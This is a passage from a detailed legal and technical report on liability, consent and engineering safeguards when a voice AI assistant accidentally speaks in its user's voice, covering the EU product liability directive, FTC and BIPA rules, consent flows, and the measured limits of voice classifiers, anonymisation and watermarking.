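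Several parts of the directive would help someone in Ana's position:

- A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes.
- Courts must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use, or if the company withholds evidence that it has to disclose.
- A claimant who faces excessive technical difficulty may need to prove only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.
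- A third party's act, including a criminal's, does not reduce the manufacturer's liability.
- A company cannot exclude its liability in its terms.

A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product. The reports published in 2024 make that defence almost hopeless for accidental copying.

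The obstacle is again the type of harm. The directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the claimant does not use professionally. A privacy infringement or a purely financial loss does not trigger liability by itself. Psychological injury counts if it is medically recognised, so Ana would need something like a diagnosed anxiety disorder. If a fraudster emptied her bank account, the rule about third parties would not help her, because the loss would be purely financial. She would have a better claim under the GDPR, which the directive does not affect.

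EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In the summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having done so, and Ireland had not published a draft. If Ana worked in Dublin and Ireland missed the deadline, she could not normally rely on the directive directly against a private company.

### Dividing responsibility between companies

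When a customer hears the copy, the company that decided to use the assistant on sales calls, here Ana's employer, may be involved along with the developer and the deployer. The Florida court tied the duty of care to control over the risk. On that approach, the developer would usually carry the largest share of responsibility, because only it can retrain the model. A deployer controls the assistant's settings and would take on more responsibility if it switched off a safeguard or ignored complaints.

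A developer that rents out its model can still be a defendant. Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the Character.AI app, but the Florida court allowed most claims against it to continue. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* discusses the ruling as a test of whether a model's developer can be liable like the maker of a component in someone else's product.

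A deployer also cannot rely solely on the developer's safety report. OpenAI's 2024 evaluations focused on ChatGPT's own interface, and outside testing of the service for other businesses was still under way when the system card appeared. A deployer that built on that service needed to ask whether the classifier protected its users too. If it never asked, Ana could argue that the deployer breached its own duty.

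Companies often divide losses between themselves through an indemnity, a promise by one to cover the other's losses, commonly up to a cap. If a court orders the deployer to pay a customer $40,000, and the developer's indemnity is capped at the $12,000 in fees that the deployer paid that year, the deployer bears the other $28,000. An indemnity is also useful only if the company that gave it can pay, as Lovo's bankruptcy illustrates.

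None of this binds Ana, who can sue any company that wronged her. The terms she accepted may limit her claims against the deployer, at least in negligence, but they do not limit Ben's.

Under the EU directive, the deployer and the developer can each be liable for all the damage if the model is a defective component of the assistant. The developer has a defence if it proves that the defect came from the assistant's design or the deployer's instructions. A very small developer can agree with the deployer in advance that the deployer will not seek reimbursement, though the injured person can still sue both. Reed Smith advises companies to settle in their contracts who must supply safety updates and who must hand over the information needed to defend a claim. For a copied voice, that information is the audio and the classifier's logs.

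### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without an injured plaintiff. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A misleading claim can be deceptive even if the company believed it, so a deployer that promised "our assistant speaks only in approved voices" would risk a deception claim after the first copy. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The FTC does not ordinarily count distress alone as substantial injury, but a small financial harm to many people can qualify.

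The FTC's 2023 *Policy Statement of the Federal Trade Commission on Biometric Information* treats a recording of an identifiable person's voice as biometric information, whatever the technology's purpose, and so avoids the American argument over voiceprints. According to *FTC Adopts Policy Statement on Biometric Data*, the practices the FTC targets include failing to promptly address known or foreseeable risks and failing to evaluate the practices of third parties. The first describes a developer that discloses a fault but doesn't fix it, and the second describes a deployer that never checks the model it rents.

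The *Policy Statement on Biometric Information and Section 5 of the FTC Act* is not binding, and the FTC would still have to prove a breach of the Act itself. All three commissioners named on the statement have since left, so the agency's current leaders may give it less weight.

The FTC's best-known case on voice data concerned Amazon's Alexa. In 2023, the FTC alleged that Amazon had told users they could delete their voice recordings, then kept some of the data for years and used it to improve Alexa. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million and to stop creating or improving products with voice data that users had asked it to delete. An order like that would matter to Ana if a developer trained a model on recordings she had deleted and the model later spoke in her voice. It offers less guidance on a copy made from the current conversation, because no promise about deletion was broken.

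The $25 million was a penalty for alleged breaches of children's privacy rules. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of section 5 alone, and individuals cannot sue under the Act. The FTC usually orders the company to make specific changes, with civil penalties if the company later disobeys.

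## What valid consent would have to cover

A company worried about these claims probably could not get Ana's consent to the copying by adding a line to its terms such as "The assistant may occasionally speak in your voice." People normally consent to something a company plans to do, but the developer regards the copying as a fault and tries to prevent it, so it cannot tell her when the assistant will copy her voice, what it will say or who will hear it.

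Reading the line as permission would be too broad, because it would let the company use Ana's voice on purpose. But if a court read it as a warning, Ana would not have consented to anything. A patient who signs a form listing infection as a risk agrees to the operation, but can still sue a surgeon who did not wash his hands. A warning may help a company defend a negligence claim, but it does not replace the consent that privacy and publicity laws require.

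The deployer can still ask for consent to the things it does deliberately, and there are several of those.

### Five separate permissions

The first permission is for capture, which means taking in Ana's speech and processing it to answer her. She cannot use a voice assistant without this.

Biometric analysis of a user's voice produces data that can tell her apart from other speakers. She might want this analysis for logging in and refuse it for everything else. Some safeguards against copying also need it.

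Synthesis generates new speech in the user's voice. Someone who is losing the ability to speak might welcome this, but would want to decide who can use the voice and for what. Most people talking to an assistant have no reason to allow it.

Storage exposes Ana to leaks even if no model learns from her recordings. Training has longer-lasting effects, because deleting a recording does not remove what a model has learned from it. She might also agree to her recordings being used to train a speech recogniser, which helps it understand her accent, but not a speech generator, which they could help to produce her voice.

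Companies have a commercial reason to merge these permissions. The law firm ZwillGen, in *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026), observes that the easiest data for an AI company to obtain is the data already passing through its product. A single "I agree" at sign-up may then appear to cover everything from answering the user's first request to training the next model.

### Three legal standards

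| | BIPA's written release | GDPR consent | Permission under publicity law |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a company needs it | Before collecting a voiceprint | When it has no other lawful basis; explicit consent is the usual route for identifying people by voice | Before using a voice commercially |
| Form | A signature, which may be electronic | A clear affirmative act; an express statement if consent must be explicit | Written in Illinois and New York; California's statute requires prior consent in any form |
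| What the person must know | That the company is collecting the data, why, and for how long | Who is using the data, for which purposes, and that she can withdraw | No set list; the wording determines what the company may do |
| Can an employer insist on it? | Yes | Rarely | Usually, within limits on digital replicas |
| Withdrawal | No express right | At any time, as easily as she agreed | Depends on the agreement |
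| General terms of service | Enough only if they contain the required notice and she signs them | Not enough | Doubtful unless they clearly cover her voice |

BIPA's standard mainly concerns the form and content of consent. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), an electronic signature can be a sound if the person intends to sign a record and the company links the sound to it. Ana could therefore sign by saying "I agree". But a speech-to-speech assistant should ask her to tap the screen instead, because it would encode her voice before she had finished giving permission aloud.

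Some of BIPA's rules apply whatever Ana signs. A release cannot extend the deadline for destroying her data, and the ban on profiting from biometric data has no exception for consent. Her signature would therefore probably be no defence if selling a model also spread her voiceprint.

The GDPR's standard depends more on whether the person had a real choice. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) presume that consent is not free if it is a non-negotiable part of a company's terms. Their example is a photo-editing app that works only if users share their location and accept targeted advertising. Editing a photograph requires neither, so the consent is invalid. Ana's consent to training would have the same defect if the assistant refused to answer her without it. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EDPB Adopts Updated Consent Guidance* (2020), companies also cannot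 rely on pre-ticked boxes or on consent language that users accept as part of a general privacy policy.

However, a deployer in Europe should not ask for consent to everything. If it relies on its contract with Ana to process her speech and answer her, also asking for her consent to that processing would wrongly suggest that she could stop it by withdrawing consent and still use the assistant.

Publicity statutes give little detail on how a company should ask for consent. Many online terms license the company to use whatever content people submit, which might cover a recording of Ana. But the copied speech contains words she never submitted, so the licence would have to cover her voice itself. The Lovo actors had sold recordings for stated purposes, and the court let them sue over clones that went beyond those purposes. In Fraley v. Facebook, the judge also declined to rule at the outset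 that Facebook's terms had authorised it to put users in advertisements.

Under Illinois's Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act of 2024, a clause in a contract for someone's services is unenforceable if three conditions are all met: the clause allows a digital replica to do work they would otherwise have done in person, it does not describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and they had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. Ana's employer could not safely rely on such a clause if it wanted the assistant to make her sales calls in her voice. The Act suggests how specific a permission for voice synthesis should be, although it was not written for accidental slips.

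### Why a Californian lost on Meta's terms

A recent California ruling accepted general terms of service as consent under a different law, one against hacking. Nicholas Robinson, a California resident, sued Meta under that law, alleging that it collected his voiceprint when he made a Messenger call. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the suit on 15 September 2026 because Robinson had consented to the alleged collection by accepting Meta's terms, MediaPost reports. Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* describes the suit as a proposed class action, and most other users would also have had to accept terms.

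Other judges in the same federal district have also given weight to Meta's permissions. MediaPost's *Judge Sides With Meta In Battle Over Location Data* reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed a suit because the allegations would not show that Meta knew it lacked users' permission. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Data Privacy Class Lawsuit Over Food Bank Sites* (2026) reports that Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler held in April 2026 that people agree to Meta's privacy policy by continuing to use their accounts. She accepted that the plaintiffs might not have consented to sharing medical and financial data, but dismissed their suit anyway.

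This reasoning may not work in Illinois. An anti-hacking claim fails if the company had permission, but a BIPA claim can succeed even if the user gave general permission, because BIPA still requires the written notice and the release. Meta's notice that voice recordings "may be used to identify you" does not mention voiceprints or how long Meta keeps them, and continuing to use an account does not count as signing the release.

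A court may not accept that these missing details are mere technicalities. In *Natalie Delgado v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), Judge Illston of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected a similar argument from Meta, which contrasted actual harm with "technical violations". She relied on an earlier ruling that the Illinois legislature regarded a breach of BIPA's procedures as a real harm in itself.

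Companies can reasonably argue that well-drafted terms secure consent. BIPA does not require a separate document, and a click can be an electronic signature. If Ana's terms had contained the full biometric notice and she had clicked a button beneath a link to them, the deployer could claim to have a release. Ana could answer that the Act requires "informed" written consent and that a notice deep inside a linked document had not informed her. She accepted only ordinary terms, so she would probably not need that argument.

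Rosenstengel's order in *Hartman et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* concerns face scans but describes a sign-up process much like Ana's. According to a note on the screen, users who clicked "Sign Up" confirmed that they had read and agreed to Meta's terms, which they could open through a link but not change. Rosenstengel thought the terms looked like an adhesion contract, which the stronger party drafts and the weaker party can only accept or refuse. She declined to decide whether people can waive their BIPA rights by contract, so companies may still raise that question.

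Using the same terms for everyone can also make a company easier to sue. In Zaluda, the case over Siri, Apple's privacy policies were uniform and lacked the notice, consent or retention details that BIPA requires, according to Duane Morris' *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class* (2026). If Siri's data are voiceprints, the omission affects every user in the class.

### People who never see the sign-up screen

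Ben could not have accepted any of these terms. BIPA applies to the data of "a person" as well as a customer, with no exception for bystanders. Ana cannot sign for him, because only he or his legally authorised representative can.

Makers of meeting assistants have tried to rely on the person who switched the assistant on, as Otter did when it argued that it merely provided a service at the direction of the account holder or meeting host. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that a federal judge let claims under wiretap law and BIPA proceed in August 2026, partly because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter used their conversations for its own products. The judge also found that several plaintiffs had not adequately alleged a reasonable expectation of privacy, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action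 Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026). Ben could have the same difficulty if he was speaking in an open office, although BIPA does not require him to show that his conversation was private.

Holland & Knight (2026) advises companies to obtain and document express consent from all participants before AI processing begins. Companies can do this for a scheduled meeting by sending everyone a notice with the invitation. It is much harder at Ana's desk, where Ben may walk past while she is talking.

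The two legal systems differ most sharply over employees. BIPA lets an employer require a release "as a condition of employment", so Ana's employer could ask everyone in the Illinois office to sign one covering both the deployer and the developer. Warehouse workers for the grocer Fresh Thyme alleged that it skipped this step and enrolled their voices in a headset system without consent, according to Biometric Update's *Some big names sweated a hot summer with biometric privacy court cases*, and a judge let their suit proceed.

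In Dublin, a compulsory release would have little value. The EDPB considers that employees can consent freely only in exceptional circumstances, when refusing has no adverse consequences. Its guidelines give the example of a film crew in an office, where staff who refuse to appear in the background get equivalent desks elsewhere during filming. An employer could offer Ben something similar by keeping voice assistants out of part of the office, although he would need that option every day.

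Under BIPA, a parent can receive the notice and sign the release for a child, but an ordinary account screen may not be enough. In *Hartman*, a mother created Messenger Kids accounts by tapping a button, which the terms treated as agreement on her children's behalf. According to the case list in Law360's *Hartman et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Judge Rosenstengel had earlier ruled that BIPA does not conflict with a federal law protecting children online, so a company cannot assume that following the federal law is enough in Illinois.

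The federal rules generally require a parent's verifiable consent before a children's service collects personal information from a child under 13. They make an exception for a voice recording that the service uses only to answer the child and then immediately deletes. Training a model on the recording would fall outside the exception. In Ireland, a child must be 16 to consent to an online service's use of personal data without a parent. None of these rules helps much when a child talks to an assistant through an adult's account. A company could estimate age from the voice, but it would have to analyse the child's voice before anyone had consented.

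Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) describes a case in which a woman who ordered a pizza by phone alleged that her call went through an AI company's servers without her knowledge. Judge Illston let her wiretap claims proceed. A clear announcement at the start of the call might have established consent under the wiretap law, but it could not satisfy BIPA, which requires written notice. The business would have to send a text message or email first and wait for a signature.

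If the voice agent places the call, US telephone rules generally require the recipient's prior consent to a call in an artificial voice. That consent does not permit a company to make a voiceprint or keep the recording for training.

### How cloning products ask

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft each have a service that copies voices on purpose, and each requires the speaker to record a set statement of consent. A system can compare that recording with the sample the customer wants to clone. A match makes it more likely that the person being cloned agreed, and the company keeps a record of what the person said.

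A spoken consent check is weaker if the phrase never changes, because someone could produce it with another cloning service. Asking for a random phrase, live and within a few seconds, makes a prepared recording less useful. It does not stop a tool that converts speech in real time, and it is less reliable proof of identity now that cloning needs only a few seconds of audio. Comparing the voice in the check with the voice to be cloned is also biometric analysis, which may need its own release in Illinois.

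Some companies have not used even this check. In 2025, Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products and found that four of them (ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify) had no technical way to ensure that the speaker had consented. They only required the customer to tick a box confirming the right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI had stronger checks. The market has changed somewhat since then, as Meta bought PlayHT's maker in 2025 and Lovo filed for bankruptcy in 2026. But a ticked box is still poor evidence of consent because the person who ticks it may not be the person whose voice is on the recording.

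Ana could also cite these products in her favour. If a company requires a recorded statement before it will deliberately clone someone's voice, it can hardly argue that a click on general terms authorised it to reproduce hers. But the same checks would not have prevented the accidental copying of her voice, because nobody requested the copy.

### A consent flow for Ana's assistant

The deployer could put most of this into a short series of screens. Before the microphone turned on, Ana would see a written notice naming the deployer and the developer. It would explain that they will process her voice to answer her, that this may create data that counts as a voiceprint under Illinois law, and how long each company will keep that data. She could tap to sign, or type instead of speaking. The full terms would be on another page.

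If the company's notice uses the word "voiceprint", Ana's lawyer could quote it against the company, as the musicians suing Google have done with a notice that uses the word. Saying that the data "may" count as a voiceprint reduces that risk and still gives Ana the information BIPA requires. A company that leaves the word out to avoid an admission may end up with no valid release.

| Permission | Setting at the start | What Ana can change |
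|---|---|---|
| Capture and encoding | Off until she signs | Choose voice or text |
| Recognising her by voice | Off | Turn it on for login, after a separate release |
| Storage | Seven days, to investigate faults | Delete sooner, or save a particular conversation |
| Training | Off | Allow it separately for understanding speech and for generating it |
| Speaking in her voice | Off, and not offered during sign-up | Use a separate tool that requires a recorded statement |

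The seven days are a compromise between limiting leaks and keeping evidence of a copy. A "Report this reply" button could preserve the relevant clip for longer. If a safeguard has to measure her voice, the first notice should state that purpose and when the company deletes the measurement.

Ana should be able to withdraw consent with one tap on the same settings page. The assistant then stops listening, and the deployer deletes her recordings and any embeddings and instructs the developer to do the same. If she refuses consent, she can still use the service by text. BIPA gives her no express right to withdraw, but offering the same control everywhere is simpler than running a weaker version for Illinois.

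Consent to training needs an extra step because a company cannot easily reverse training. If Ana agrees, the deployer could hold her recordings for 30 days before adding them to a training set. During that time, she could withdraw them completely. Afterwards, the deployer could promise only to leave them out of future training, and it should explain this in the notice before she agrees.

If the assistant speaks in the wrong voice, Ana should receive a message during the session:

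> At 10:42, the assistant spoke for about four seconds in a voice that was not its own. The voice may have sounded like you or someone near you. You can play, save or delete the clip.

The wording is cautious because an output classifier that compares speech only with the preset voice can detect that the voice is wrong, but not whose it is. If a customer was on the line, the message should say so. The deployer should also promptly tell the customer that the assistant spoke those words, before anyone acts on a price that Ana never offered. Leaving the misunderstanding uncorrected could cost the company more than sending what looks like an admission, though its lawyers may dislike doing so.

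For Ben, the assistant could use a headset microphone that picks up less of the room, listen only while Ana presses a button, and display a sign while listening. A web address on the sign would let him ask about his data without opening an account.

### What the flow cannot solve

The sign would tell Ben about the assistant, but it would not obtain his release. If he speaks before he notices it, the system may already have encoded his voice. Asking all staff to sign in advance works better in Illinois than in Dublin, and it does not cover visitors. Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies* advises firms to check whether their consent model addresses people who do not use the product. For an assistant in a shared room, disabling voice may be the only complete solution.

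The consent flow also depends on where people live. The lawyer Sarah Schmidt notes the need for broader legislation to protect people outside Illinois, according to BLB&G (2026), a summary of her article on the suits over training. Until such legislation exists, a company could give Ana every choice in the table and offer a user in another state only a link to its terms.

Withdrawing consent does not recover a recording or voiceprint that has already leaked, even if the company deletes its own copy. Loevy & Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026) points out that a person cannot replace her voice the way an agency can reissue a Social Security number.

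Ana still has not consented to the four seconds of copied speech. A valid release could defeat her BIPA claim over the collection of her voiceprint, but she could still complain about what the assistant said to a customer in her voice. If the classifier misses the copy, the assistant plays it and Ana receives no message about it.

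## Safeguards a developer can build, and how well they work

Since the user's consent does not cover an accidental copy of their voice, the developer has to prevent one or stop it before anyone hears it. If the user sues, a court will want to know which safeguards the developer built and how well it tested them. For GPT-4o, OpenAI trained the model to keep to preset voices, offered users only those voices, checked the output as the model spoke, and ended the conversation if the voice was not the preset one. The developer also has to decide what to do with any recording of the copied voice.

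### Training and preset voices

Training a model to use an assigned voice makes it less likely to copy the user's voice, but doesn't remove its ability to do so. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on example conversations in which the ideal reply used the voice sampled in the system message, so the model learned to take its voice from that sample rather than from the user. Moshi's developers trained it with one consistent voice, but 1.3 percent of its speech was still closer to the other speaker's voice than to Moshi's own.

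Limiting an assistant to a fixed menu of voices stops users from requesting a clone of a named person, but it does less against accidental copying, which happens without a request. ChatGPT now has nine predefined voices, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Such a menu helps against accidents mainly because a program can compare the assistant's speech with a short list of approved voices.

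### Checking the voice as the assistant speaks

OpenAI's output classifier ran while GPT-4o was generating audio and blocked the output if the speaker did not match the chosen preset voice. OpenAI published these results in August 2024:

| Language | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

The test set included speech in other preset voices, clips in which the model had used a voice from the prompt, and various human samples. OpenAI wrote that the system caught 100 percent of "meaningful deviations" from the preset voice. OpenAI did not define "meaningful" or disclose how many clips it used, how many copied a user's voice, or how different a voice had to be for the system to flag it.

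OpenAI also did not disclose how much of a copy the user heard before the block. The published figures describe performance over a whole conversation, so perfect recall could include copies the classifier caught partway through. A program needs some speech before it can judge a voice. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026) measures how an assistant's voice changes during long conversations, using three-second chunks and discarding any remainder shorter than two seconds. A live detector that needed two seconds of speech could let half of Ana's four-second copy through.

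The developer could hold back each reply until the check was complete, but users would notice the wait. GPT-4o took about a third of a second on average to respond, and a two-second delay would make it feel as slow as older assistants.

OpenAI acknowledged that the synthetic speech in many of its evaluations might not reflect background noise or people talking over one another. It had linked some of the actual cases of voice copying to short, often inaudible messages, so a classifier tested mostly on clean speech might do worse when copying is most likely.

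### What precision and recall leave out

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real deviations that the classifier catches:

precision = correct alarms / all alarms

recall = deviations caught / all deviations

Suppose, hypothetically, that a test set contains 1,000 deviations and 1,000 normal clips. With a recall of 1.0, the classifier catches all 1,000 deviations. A precision of 0.96 then implies about 42 false alarms:

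1,000 / 0.96 − 1,000 ≈ 42

The classifier wrongly flagged 4.2 percent of the normal clips. Suppose it monitors a live service where a real deviation occurs once in 100,000 conversations, and it wrongly flags the same percentage of normal conversations.

| | Hypothetical test set | Hypothetical live service |
|---|---|---|
| Clips or conversations | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Real deviations, all caught | 1,000 | 1 |
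| False alarms | 42 | About 4,200 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 96 percent | 0.02 percent |

The classifier is no worse than before, but nearly every block on the live service is a mistake because there are far more normal conversations it can wrongly block. OpenAI says more than 150 million people a week use ChatGPT's voice features, including dictation. If they held 150 million spoken conversations a week, these invented rates would produce 1,500 real copies and about 6.3 million wrongly ended conversations.

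Few companies would tolerate false alarms on 4.2 percent of normal clips, so GPT-4o's real rate was probably much lower. If the test set had contained 100,000 normal clips instead of 1,000, the same 42 false alarms would be a rate of 0.042 percent, and the precision would still match the published figure. Without knowing the mix of clips, an outsider cannot work out how often the classifier interrupted ordinary users. OpenAI acknowledged that it might disconnect more conversations than necessary in languages other than English.

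False alarms put pressure on the developer to make the classifier less sensitive, and a less sensitive classifier misses more copies. A company that adjusts the threshold to reduce complaints can no longer rely on the recall it measured before.

Perfect recall is also less reassuring when the test is small. Suppose that a developer runs 300 trials and the classifier misses nothing. If its true miss rate were 1 percent, the chance of such a clean result would be:

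(1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 0.05

At 95 percent confidence, the developer can therefore rule out only miss rates above about 1 percent. On the hypothetical service that copies a user's voice ten times a day, a 1 percent miss rate would let about 37 copies a year reach someone. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 trials without a miss, and the result would apply to real use only if the test clips resembled the copies that occur there.

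### Ending the conversation and isolating the clip

When the classifier detected the wrong voice, OpenAI ended the conversation. This is abrupt, but continuing would leave the copied speech in the model's context, where it makes further speech in the same voice more likely. A developer could instead delete the faulty reply from the context and let the assistant start again, if tests first showed that the voice did not return.

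Ending the call is a poor response if a customer is on the line, because the customer may have just heard the assistant agree to a price in the user's voice. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes a system that can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message or, in higher-risk cases, end the conversation. OpenAI designed these responses for unsafe content, but a deployer could play a recorded message in the assistant's preset voice to tell the customer that an automated assistant had been speaking.

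The company should then keep the clip out of the conversation's saved memory and any training set. Because the clip is also evidence, it is better to move it to separate, encrypted storage that only the people investigating the fault can open than to delete it at once. The company should delete it on a fixed date unless Ana asks for a copy or a dispute begins.

### What developers have published since 2024

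Newer system cards reveal less about this fault than the GPT-4o card. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that GPT-Live has safeguards against imitating a real person's voice, but did not describe them. The GPT-Live card gives scores for sexual content, self-harm, emotional reliance and several other subjects, but no precision or recall for a voice check.

The card reports that red teamers tested the models without system-level safeguards and found their handling of voice cloning and impersonation "policy-compliant by default". This is encouraging because it suggests that the model itself resists imitating voices, even without a classifier. But OpenAI did not publish the number of attempts, and the phrase better fits a test of whether the model imitates a voice when asked than a test of whether it does so unprompted.

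Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) is the model card for a leading commercial voice model. It gives results for conversation, reasoning about sound and using software tools, but includes no test of whether the model's voice stays the same. It refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for risks and safeguards.

Google has been more open about its live translator. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) warns that voices can shift after long pauses or "get stuck on one voice" when several people speak in quick succession. The card doesn't describe this as copying a user or give a rate. If listeners rely on the voices to tell speakers apart, a stuck voice could lead them to attribute one person's words to another. The warning could also be evidence that Google knew its voices were unstable.

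Deployers have particular reason to ask what a vendor's safeguards cover. In May 2026, OpenAI told businesses that classifiers monitor sessions on its Realtime API and can halt those that break its rules on harmful content. The announcement does not mention a check for whether the assistant is speaking in the wrong voice. OpenAI invites businesses to add their own safeguards, but to catch a wrong voice, these would have to check the sound as well as the transcript.

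### When the detector measures the user's voice

To tell a user that the assistant copied her voice and not someone else's, a program would have to compare the output with a speaker embedding, a numerical representation of her voice. That embedding may itself be a voiceprint. Section 15(b) of Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires a written release before a company collects a voiceprint and makes no exception for safety checks, so a developer who runs this check without a release could break the law.

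No court appears to have ruled on a detector of this kind. The designs below differ in how far they avoid the problem.

| Design | Does it measure the user's voice? | Does it avoid the BIPA problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the output with the user's voice on a server | Yes, in every conversation | No |
| Do the same, but discard the embeddings at once | Yes, briefly | Only the problem of keeping them |
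| Do the same, but only on the user's device | Yes, but the company may never hold the result | Probably, if no embedding leaves the device |
| Compare the output only with the preset voice | Only indirectly, if the output is a copy | Mostly |
| Compare the output with the assistant's own earlier speech | Only indirectly, if the output is a copy | Mostly |

Discarding an embedding after a second reduces the damage a leak could do and makes it easy to meet the deadline for destruction. But deleting it does not make up for a missing release. The face-signature argument from Zellmer is also weaker here, because the detector creates the embedding to compare it with another voice. The GDPR applies even to data that a company holds only for a moment.

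Running the comparison on Ana's computer is more promising. The Samsung ruling on face data kept on customers' phones suggests that the company would not possess or collect her embedding. That advantage would disappear if the detector sent the company her embedding with each alarm. The detector may also miss what the assistant says directly to a customer over the phone network, because the sound may never pass through Ana's device. A microphone in a shared office also picks up Ben, so a program that measures "the user's voice" may measure his as well.

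Comparing the output only with the preset voice is the safest choice legally. The actor who recorded that voice can sign a release, and in almost every conversation the program measures only the assistant's voice. If the output copies the user's voice, the company can limit the remaining risk by discarding the embedding and keeping only the similarity score, a single number that cannot identify anyone.

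Researchers have also tried using the assistant's own speech as the reference. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models* averages embeddings from the first minute of a session and compares later chunks with that average. *A Novel Automatic Framework for Speaker Drift Detection in Synthesized Speech* (2026) splits each utterance into three parts, compares neighbouring parts and has a language model judge the scores. That method suits a voice that changes mid-sentence, as in OpenAI's clip, but a reply spoken entirely in Ana's voice would pass because all three parts would match. If an assistant has a fixed preset voice, that voice is a better reference.

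Developers can compare an assistant's output with the user's voice in the laboratory. Défossez and colleagues used a synthetic second speaker as the user, so their test did not involve anyone's biometric rights. Before launch, a deployer could run the same kind of test on a rented model, adding coughs, interruptions and a second voice in the room.

### Removing the speaker from the input

A more ambitious safeguard disguises the user's voice before the model receives it, so the model has no sample of her real voice to copy. This also addresses the BIPA claim about encoding, which blocking the output cannot do. Training a model to refuse to identify speakers is a weaker remedy, because the model may still hold the identifying information when it refuses. OpenAI raised GPT-4o's rate of correct refusals to identify people by voice from 83 to 98 percent.

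In *LiveAnon*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a system that disguises a speaker's voice as she talks. A speech recogniser extracts her words and some of the emotion in her speech. A second model takes a three-second sample of a stranger's voice and continues it, using her words. This uses the same ability to continue a voice that causes accidental copying, but with a voice the developer has chosen. If an assistant copied the disguised speech, the result should sound like the stranger, who would need to have agreed to this use.

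The usual measure of anonymity is the attacker's equal error rate, where 50 percent means the attacker is guessing. The result depends heavily on what the attacker knows. Against an attacker trained only on ordinary speech, LiveAnon reached 48.8 percent. When the attacker had trained on disguised speech, LiveAnon's rate fell to 32.3 percent, while the other live systems in the comparison scored between 14.6 and 21.8 percent. A stronger attacker, pretrained on a large collection of converted voices, reduced LiveAnon's rate to 18 percent.

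*The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026), a paper from a research competition on disguising voices, warns that a system can score well because the attackers used to test it were weak. It also reports that the timing and rhythm of speech can still reveal the speaker after the sound of the voice has changed.

*Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models* applied a similar disguise to two assistants and tried to recognise users from the models' internal states:

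| Assistant | Error rate without disguise | Error rate with disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 6.4 percent | 36.9 percent |
| SALM-Duplex, usual encoder | 28.5 percent | 34.6 percent |
| SALM-Duplex, encoder designed to reconstruct sound | 11.2 percent | 41.0 percent |

These results come from the weaker kind of attacker, so the real protection may be lower. That protection also weakened somewhat as conversations with Moshi grew longer. The disguise also made Moshi a worse assistant. Its average response time rose from 0.50 to 0.72 seconds, its success at taking turns fell from 85 to 72 percent, and its answers matched the reference answers less closely.

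Comparing the two SALM-Duplex rows is fairer than comparing Moshi with SALM-Duplex, because the researchers changed the encoder within one system. The encoder adapted from speech recognition revealed much less about the speaker than the one designed to reconstruct sound, and it produced better answers. This result comes from one research system, but it weakens the argument that a good assistant has to preserve the user's voice in such detail.

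Anonymisation gives a company good evidence that it could not identify Ana, though courts have not decided what error rate would be enough under BIPA. If anonymisation runs on the deployer's server, the deployer receives her real voice first. Running it on her computer would avoid that, but Kim and colleagues' system added a delay of 340 to 500 milliseconds even on a powerful graphics card. Neither study measured how often an assistant copied its user's voice after the input was anonymised.

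### Watermarking the output

A watermark is a signal that listeners cannot hear but a detector can find. It can help Ana prove that a machine spoke the words a customer attributes to her. It does not prevent copying, and it does not show whose voice the assistant used, because speech in the preset voice is marked too.

Since 31 July 2026, supported audio from GPT-Live has carried SynthID, a watermark that OpenAI's public tool can detect. Ana or the customer could upload up to 60 seconds of the call to the tool. OpenAI's *Content provenance* says a positive result is evidence of one particular signal, not a complete history of the file, and warns users not to infer which account produced the audio. A negative result does not prove that a human was speaking, because editing or compression may have weakened the watermark.

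Compression is a serious problem for publicly tested watermarks. A neural codec, such as the encoder and decoder in Moshi, turns sound into tokens and then rebuilds it, discarding details that can carry a watermark. Défossez and colleagues added a watermark called AudioSeal to ten-second clips of Moshi's speech. Its average detection score was 0.9999 on untouched audio but 0.08 after one pass through Moshi's codec, about the same as for speech with no watermark.

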